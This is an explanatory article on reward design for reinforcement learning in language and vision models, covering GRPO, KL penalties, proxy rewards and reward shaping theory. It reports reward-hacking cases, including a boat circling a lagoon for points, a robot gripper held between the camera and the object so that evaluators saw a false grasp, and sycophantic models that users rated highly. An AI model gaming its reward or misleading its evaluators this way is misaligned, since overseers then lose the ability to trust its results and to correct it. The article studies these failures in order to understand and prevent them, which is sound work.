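# Designing reward functions for reinforcement learning on language and vision tasks

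## What a reward function is and how it steers learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, a rule called the reward function turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make high-reward behaviour more likely. In chess, the game supplies the reward function: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A summary of a news article, a caption for a photograph or a robot's walk has no built-in score, so somebody has to devise a reward function for it, a task called reward design.

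A simple reward can greatly improve a model's performance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, describes a language model whose accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the reasoning between specified tags. The researchers supplied no worked solutions during this training.

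### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the learner is in a state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The learner takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number rₜ. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights.

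Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counted for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Changing γ can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the best policy is to take the 1 now. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 1.81, so the best policy is to wait.

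Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the policy gradient, the simplest way of learning from returns, in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*. The policy makes a complete attempt, or rollout, and the algorithm then shifts the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. Most versions first subtract a baseline from the return, roughly the return expected from that state, and use the difference, called the advantage. If every return lies between 90 and 100, raw returns push the probability of every sampled action up, while advantages push down the probability of actions with below-average returns. Subtracting the baseline makes the update much less noisy without changing its average direction.

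*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward matching the task exactly is often sparse, such as 1 on success and 0 otherwise. A policy that never succeeds receives only zeros, which give no information about which action to change. A dense reward gives a number at most steps, such as the distance a robot hand has moved toward a cup. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), designers face a trade-off between the two, because intermediate rewards speed up learning but can pull the policy away from the goal, while a faithful success signal can be too rare to learn from.

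### Text, images and robots in the same terms

Writing text fits this scheme closely. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines the first state as the user's prompt, each action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and each later state as the prompt plus the tokens so far. The environment does little more than append each new token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the reward usually arrives only at the last token. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore usually involves a thousand decisions but receives only one reward.

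Wu and colleagues use the same formulas for image generation but change what counts as an action. In generators that build a picture patch by patch, each patch is an action. In diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, the action is the noise term at each step. A reward for how well the picture matches the prompt can come once the picture is finished.

In visual question answering, the prompt contains an image as well as a question, and the actions are again tokens. If the answer is a word or a number, a program can compare it with the known answer. If the task is to mark an object, the program can compute intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and annotated regions divided by the total area they cover. In an example from Wu and colleagues, any mask with an IoU of at least 0.9 receives a reward of 1.

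Agents that act from camera images or screenshots come closest to the original idea of reinforcement learning. The policy receives an instruction and the current image, and its action is a motor command or a mouse click. The image is only a partial view of the state, since a camera can't capture what is behind a cupboard door. The environment matters a great deal here, because a dropped cup changes every state that follows, and the reward may depend on things no camera records, such as how hard a gripper squeezes.

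### How GRPO turns scores into updates

An algorithm still has to convert the scores into changes in the policy. For language models the long-standing choice was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the return and so provide the baseline. That second network costs memory, and it is hard to train when only the last token carries a reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

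Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the rollout receives that same advantage. Take four answers to one mathematics question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
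| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 4.33 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the update makes all the tokens of the one correct answer more likely and those of the other three less likely. The fewer correct answers a group has, the more strongly the update favors each one. Like PPO, GRPO also clips the update, so raising or lowering a token's probability further gains nothing once it has moved too far in that direction from its value at sampling time. DeepSeek used larger groups, with 64 rollouts per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

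Multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing, because the division cancels it. The model also learns nothing from a group with identical scores, as in the table's last row, so a question that is far too hard or far too easy is wasted. (Software typically adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.) For hard questions, *LamPO* (2026) adds a small dense reward for similarity to a reference solution, which gives wrong answers different scores.

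The calculation also doesn't depend on why an answer scored high. *DeepSeek-R1* weighted correctness and formatting equally. Suppose each is worth 1, and all four answers are wrong but one formats its tags correctly. The rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 0, so the wrong answer with correct tags gets the same push as the correct answer in the first row.

### The KL penalty

Most recipes for language models also charge the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree. Training then maximises

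expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where β sets the price of drifting.

When rewards are simply right or wrong, the penalty's effect can be calculated exactly. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 10%, another correct answer 30%, and wrong answers the remaining 60%. Without the penalty, any policy that avoids wrong answers earns full reward, even if it always gives the first answer. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each correct answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Correct answers then make up 64% of the output at β = 1 and about 97% at β = 0.25. In both cases, the second answer stays three times as likely as the first. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that as β shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to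 correct answers, which here gives the two answers probabilities of 25% and 75%. The penalty therefore preserves variety among correct answers that could be lost if the model were trained on the reward alone.

The penalty does not fix a bad reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not affect the direction, because its formula does not depend on which answers are actually correct. If a faulty checker accepts a wrong answer, the factor e^(1/β) applies to that answer too.

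Use of the KL penalty varies. The coefficient β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. Some recent recipes drop the penalty as too conservative for long reasoning. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, reports that GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the only reward came at the end, with errors rising during training. Those were controlled tests on models trained from scratch, and the penalty kept the policy close to a recent snapshot of itself, so they are probably weak evidence about whether a large pretrained model needs to be kept close to its starting point.

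### The reward and the task metric

The designer uses the reward to train the policy and a task metric to judge the finished policy, such as the share of questions answered correctly or readers' ratings of a summary. The reward and the metric can be the same function, but they don't have to be, and sometimes they shouldn't be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls confusing the two one of the most common causes of bad research in the field.

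The classic demonstration comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They started from evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success and yet equips them with hunger, thirst and curiosity. Their definition takes a learner, a range of environments and a fitness function, which plays the part of the task metric. The optimal reward function is the one that leads the learner to the highest expected fitness. In the more recent notation of *MLREF* (2026), the reward design problem is to find

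best reward function = argmax over R of F(π(R))

where π(R) is the policy that a given algorithm produces when it trains on R, and F is the fitness function. (Singh and colleagues scored the learner's whole lifetime, early fumbling included. The newer version scores the trained policy.)

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated creature in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature gained one point of fitness for each step it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty, and thirst returned with a probability of 10% per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning one number to every combination of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

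The obvious reward function, which gave a positive number when the creature was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty, and 0.5 for being neither. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and performance peaked when the rewards for the two hungry states differed by 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the creature free of thirst far more of the time but produced lower fitness.

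Singh and colleagues suspect that the obvious reward failed because the learner explored too little. The learner's estimates started near zero for every action, so a small negative reward would make the actions it had tried look worse than those it hadn't, and it would try something else. A reward that never goes below zero doesn't encourage exploration in this way. If they are right, the result depends partly on this particular learner, and one that explored better might have succeeded with the plain fitness signal. The formula allows for this, since π(R) depends on the algorithm as well as on R. Booth and colleagues make the dependence explicit and define the optimal reward only relative to an algorithm, its settings and an environment.

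### Proxy rewards and the boat race

Singh and colleagues could compute fitness exactly, but nobody can do the same for most goals in language and vision. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) therefore distinguishes the true reward function, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward the designer writes down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the true reward as too complex to codify exactly.

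*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known case of a proxy going wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for finishing the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and trained a policy on it. The policy found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

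The learning worked correctly. Points were the only measure in training, and circling earned more of them than completing the course could, so circling was the better policy by that measure. DeepMind (2020) interprets the targets as a shaping reward (a bonus for progress along the way) that changed which policy was best.

This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designer did not intend and would not accept. Formally, a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy's return and lowers the true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that this is hard to rule out. If the learner may choose any stochastic policy (one that can mix its actions in any proportions), two reward functions that rank policies differently can avoid the problem only if one of them is constant. The result shows that such a change is possible, but a particular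 training run may never reach the bad policy. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, milder mismatches are more common, such as a proxy that tracks the metric under ordinary conditions but not when conditions change.

A benchmark's own reward can have the same weakness. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, researchers wrote simple scripts that made a simulated humanoid hop facing backwards or rock in place. The scripts earned rewards comparable to those of the high-scoring trained policies on the walking and crawling tasks.

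Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. Human feedback is one of several remedies. Shaping terms add rewards along the way, and one kind, based on a potential function that scores how promising each state is, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Text-similarity scores count the words and phrases that a generated summary or caption shares with one a person wrote. A fixed rule can check the output directly when the task has a known answer, a test suite or an annotated image. Reward models are networks trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. With a rubric, the designer lists weighted criteria for a good answer, and a language model marks each as met or not. Vision-language models can grade images or video of an agent at work against a written description of its task. Language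 models can also write the reward function as code, then revise it based on how the trained policy behaves.

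## Why goals in language and vision are hard to write as a formula

These remedies differ because goals are hard to write as formulas for different reasons. People usually state only part of what they want. Many outputs can be equally good. Quality often depends on meaning and context, while simple formulas measure surface features such as word choice. Some of what matters may not appear in the text or image. One task can have all four problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For instance, a longer list of requirements doesn't help a grader who can't see the object.

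### Goals that are only partly stated

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. They spent two hours writing a reward function, which in words was

backward rotation speed × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The robot learned to flip using the formula, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls the result a lot less elegant than a flip the robot learned from about 900 human judgments. Each judgment picked the better of two video clips, and together they took less than an hour of one person's time. The comparison of elegance is the researchers' own impression of two animations, but the formula has no term for elegance, or even for landing.

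Written instructions have similar gaps. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt for a travel assistant as its main example. The prompt requires personal recommendations in a friendly tone and forbids bookings, but doesn't mention visas or the weather. A plan could meet all of these requirements but ignore entry rules, and border officers could turn the traveller away.

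The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (travel advice, explaining code and describing products) and left half of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. They did much better on formatting (70.7%) than on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as weather warnings (22.9%). The models included GPT-4o and o3-mini, and current ones can probably infer more of the omitted requirements. A reward formula, however, gives no credit for anything its author left out. If a visa reminder takes up space and earns no reward, training may remove a good habit the model already had.

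Stating every requirement isn't a full solution either. As Yang and colleagues added more requirements to a prompt, the models' success rate on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19%. In a reward function, each extra requirement also needs a weight, so somebody has to decide, for example, how many points a visa reminder is worth compared with a shorter answer.

### Many good answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sorted real requests to GPT-4 by whether they had a single valid answer. They found 26,070 open-ended requests and 8,817 closed ones, so about three-quarters had no single answer to check against. (The sample covers only short English requests from one-turn conversations, and GPT-4o did the sorting.)

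A formula that compares each output with one reference answer will give low scores to good answers that differ from the reference. A learned reward can accept more variety, but it still gives each answer a single score, even when people disagree about its quality. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each example and found that they often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models and language-model judges matched the human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality and divided the raters. The problem also arises outside text, since people disagree about which simulated movements look natural.

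The same researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Plotted by meaning in two dimensions, the 1,250 answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Many other metaphors would have been just as good. The experiment doesn't show that rewards caused the similarity, because the models may share training data or have been trained on one another's outputs.

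### Surface features and meaning

Reassurance may suit someone who has described a bereavement but be tiresome in an answer about spreadsheets. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, therefore separate stock phrases from sycophancy, which means unwarranted agreement or praise. Counting compliments measures stock phrases. Measuring sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted, because a model can endorse a bad plan without giving any compliments.

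The difficulty remains with more sophisticated scorers. Language models make errors when they judge against written criteria, and a high similarity score between an image and a description is easily mistaken for proof that a task is complete.

#### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented recent case. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the words a few times. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming.

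With GPT-5.4 the creatures became even more common, and this time staff found a pattern. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

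Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The designers had meant to reward playfulness but had unknowingly rewarded particular words.

OpenAI reports how many datasets showed the bias but not how large the bonus was. Even a small bonus could matter under GRPO. If four answers score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only correct answer in a group of four would get.

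OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate given texts). A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

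OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered such words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans talk of these and other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Whether a mention is relevant depends on context, which a count of creature words ignores.

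Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when a habit spreads like this. They fine-tuned two small models on four habits, including saying "goblin", under 15 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message), for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. When the training prompt moved the model's internal activations further from their default, the habit tended to stay limited to that prompt. This distance correlated with how limited the habit stayed, at 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

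The model learned the goblin habit from examples, without rewards, so the experiment offers a plausible explanation of the spread at OpenAI but doesn't reproduce it. A separate reinforcement learning test added a KL penalty designed to preserve a reference persona. Reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

### What the text or image leaves out

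The 2017 research behind the backflip also produced a well-known failure in vision. In one task, a robot was supposed to learn to grasp an object, again from human evaluators' choices between video clips. Instead, it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on video.

A flat image gave the evaluators too little information about depth. Collecting more judgments of the same clips would probably have reinforced the same trick. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which OpenAI says dealt with this particular problem.

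With text, it can be harder to show raters the facts they are missing. The review by Wu and colleagues reports a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who compared 11 language models with human advisers and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. Their ratings would therefore be a poor reward for training a model to give good advice. The harm is in what a person does after reading the advice, and nothing like the white lines can be added to the text to show it.

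### A goal that no state-based reward can express

A suitable reward function may not exist even when the designer knows the goal perfectly and can observe everything. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this idea for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

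Their central example has two states and two actions. Put in terms of spelling, the first state is the point where a writer must choose "colour" or "color", and the second is the choice between "centre" and "center". Either British or American spelling is fine, as long as the writer acts alike in both states. Assume for now that the state records only which word comes next, not what the writer chose before. There are four deterministic policies:

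| First choice | Second choice | Acceptable? | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British | British | Yes | a + c |
| American | American | Yes | b + d |
| British | American | No | a + d |
| American | British | No | b + c |

Here a and b are the rewards for the two options in the first state, and c and d are the (discounted) rewards in the second. The returns of the two acceptable policies, the consistent ones, add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable, inconsistent ones. Suppose both consistent policies earn the highest possible return, M. The inconsistent policies' returns must then also sum to 2M, and since neither can exceed M, both must equal M. Any reward that makes both consistent policies optimal therefore makes the inconsistent ones optimal too. Even if the consistent policies earn different returns, they can't both earn more than both inconsistent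 ones, because the sums are equal.

(Abel and colleagues actually use the mirror image, in which the learner must take each action in exactly one state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns one task into the other.)

According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a Markov reward can make a given set of policies, and no others, optimal only if that set can be described by listing the allowed actions in each state and leaving the choice among them free. "Always move in the same direction, whichever it is" can't be described this way, and neither can consistent spelling.

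Such goals aren't rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward, and the share of sets that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also proved that a suitable reward can exist for each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. Their analysis assumes a finite environment and deterministic policies, and doesn't cover how easily an agent could learn from the reward.

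### Which preferences a reward can represent

Language models avoid the spelling problem because their state contains the prompt and every token so far, so it already includes the first spelling when the model generates the second. A reward on the complete text can check whether the spellings match. A robot whose input is only the current camera image has no record of earlier steps unless the designer adds a memory to the state.

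Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, turned this into a general result. They start from preferences between histories, meaning complete records of what happened, and between lotteries over histories. Four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
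- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If all four hold, there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks every lottery correctly. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility that the step brings, u(history after the step) − u(history before it). Over a whole text, these rewards add up to the utility of the text minus a constant. But computing them may require remembering everything that has happened.

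For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences must also meet a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same step before two possible continuations may weaken the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which may differ from step to step, but can't reverse it. A preference for consistent spelling violates this condition, since "centre" is the better continuation after "colour" and the worse one after "color". Together, the five conditions are necessary and sufficient for such a reward to exist.

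Completeness may be the hardest condition for a human designer to accept. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that some philosophers consider the virtues of justice and mercy impossible to compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward cannot encode goals that involve such incomparable values or values with no common scale. The designer of an autonomous taxi's reward has to set an exchange rate between safety and punctuality, even if they believe none exists. The theorem also depends on how one connects preferences about policies with preferences about outcomes, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats other ways of connecting them as an open research direction.

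### Variety and other properties of many outputs

A reward on complete texts scores them one at a time, which is a problem when the goal concerns many texts together. Suppose a designer wants the best possible summaries with an average length of at most 100 words. A short summary has 50 words and a quality of 4, and a long one has 150 words and a quality of 10. A policy that always writes the long summary breaks the limit, so the designer prefers one that always writes the short summary. But a policy that writes each kind half the time averages exactly 100 words and a quality of 7, so the designer prefers it to both.

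No per-word penalty makes the half-and-half mixture the only best policy. With a penalty of 0.06 points per word, both summaries score 1 point, and so does every mixture of them on average. With any other penalty, one summary scores higher, and the best policy always writes that one. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on an average can violate both independence and continuity.

The same arithmetic makes variety hard to reward. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible texts, of each text's probability times its reward. If three metaphors about time each have a reward of 1, a policy that always writes "time is a river" has an expected reward of 1, and so does a policy that uses all three equally often. If a quirk in the scoring raises the river metaphor's reward to 1.01, the best policy always writes that one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example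 of rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing the three moves with equal probability the only optimal policy.

The designer has to encourage variety in another way. One option is to treat a batch of ten metaphors as a single output and reward the differences among them. Another is to add a term that depends on the policy's probabilities, such as the KL penalty, although that penalty preserves only the variety the reference model already had.

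### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Even when a perfect reward exists in theory, designers usually have to work with a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is unhackable, so that raising its return can never lower the true one. (The paper's other title is *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.)

They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a true value and a proxy reward, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't:

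| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom together beat the kitchen alone |

Leaving out the kitchen does no harm in the first row, but leaving out both the kitchen and the bedroom does harm in the second. The last two rows show that small changes in the numbers matter just as much.

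If the robot can act at random, even the first row becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5 each. One that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

When the learner may choose any stochastic policy, almost any proxy reward allows some change in policy that raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. If the learner can adjust those frequencies slightly in every direction, some adjustment will raise one return and lower the other unless the two reward functions rank policies identically or one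 of them is constant.

Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help because both sets still allow small adjustments in every direction. However, Skalse and colleagues' theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

With a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that isn't trivial and doesn't just copy its ranking, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. But the designer's own proxy may not be unhackable. Some infinite sets of policies fall between these cases because they don't allow adjustments in every direction. Skalse and colleagues give one example that permits an unhackable proxy and one in which the same simplification fails, and leave the general question open. Large language models probably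 fall in or near this middle group, since a network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts and can't represent every policy. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every imperfect reward for a language model is hackable, but it also gives no reason to assume that a particular one is safe.

Experiments can show how often training finds a harmful change of policy. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

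*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition to say that hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. A proxy therefore passes if it leads to even a mediocre improvement, but fails if it leaves the model worse than before training.

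## Reward shaping and when it leaves the goal unchanged

When a reward is too sparse to learn from, reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide the policy. Each step's reward becomes the base reward, which describes the task, plus an extra term F.

A policy can learn to collect the shaping reward F and neglect the task. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. They reported that "the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). It earned the reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

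### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of F that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in the return. The theorem holds that the shaped reward and the base reward have exactly the same optimal policies, whatever numbers the designer chooses for Φ.

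To see why, add up the discounted F terms over an attempt that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything cancels except the two ends. If the attempt stops at time T, what remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). (In an attempt that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, so the total is the same.) The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. Klassen points out that this applies to all policies, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the base reward.

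Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is in state s1, one step from s2, which is next to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. To encourage the agent to move to s2, the designer could either add a bonus of 3 every time it enters s2 or set Φ(s2) = 3 and all other potentials to zero.

| Extra reward | Return for finishing | Return for looping between s1 and s2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
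| None | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| Bonus of 3 per entry to s2 | 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 | 3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … ≈ 15.8 |
| Potential of 3 at s2 | 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9 | 2.7 − 2.7 + … = 0 |

With the plain bonus, the best policy never finishes. With the potential, entering s2 adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the reward. Leaving s2 one step later subtracts 3, which is discounted to 2.7, so each loop adds nothing overall.

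Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the environment, because any other F may make a bad policy optimal. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment. With a plain bonus of 1, looping is worth 5.3 and finishing is worth 10, so the best policy still finishes. But if the reward at the goal were only 4, finishing would be worth 4.6 and the same bonus would cause looping. Giving the bonus only once would stop the loop, though *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses, such as those language models write, can still change which policy is best.

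*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies in a single known environment. These changes include more than potential-based shaping, but the description refers to the optimal actions in each state, which the designer hopes training will find.

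The theorem also means that shaping can't repair a wrong base reward, because shaping preserves the ranking of policies even when that ranking is bad. If the plain bonus of 3 is already part of the base reward, adding the potential still leaves looping with a return of 15.8 and finishing with 12. Likewise, no potential based on progress along the course would have got OpenAI's boat out of its lagoon while the game's points remained the base reward.

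### Conditions and extensions

Grześ showed in 2017 that when attempts have a finite length, the final state must have a potential of zero. Suppose a step from s1 in another direction leads into a pit, which ends the attempt with no reward. If the designer gave the pit a potential of 12, falling in would be worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, more than the 9 for reaching the goal.

Time limits create a similar leftover, because an attempt may stop in a state whose potential isn't zero. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), which studies navigation, calculates the leftover for a limit of 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks it to at most about 4% of the largest potential. Without discounting, as is common for language models, the leftover would keep its full size.

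The potential may also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if each potential carries a time index. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) gives their formula as

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in each state. The value that earns a bonus on arrival is therefore the same value that the agent pays back on leaving. If the designer instead looks up the potential afresh at each step, the terms may no longer cancel. Suppose Φ(s2) is 3 when the agent enters s2 but has dropped to 1 when it leaves. The agent earns 2.7 and pays back only 0.9, so the loop makes a profit.

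When the potential changes during training, the shaped rewards the learner trains on change too, even if the optimal policies stay the same. Bahrpeyma (2026) surveys dynamic shaping methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and describes how the speed of these changes relates to the stability of learning as an open question.

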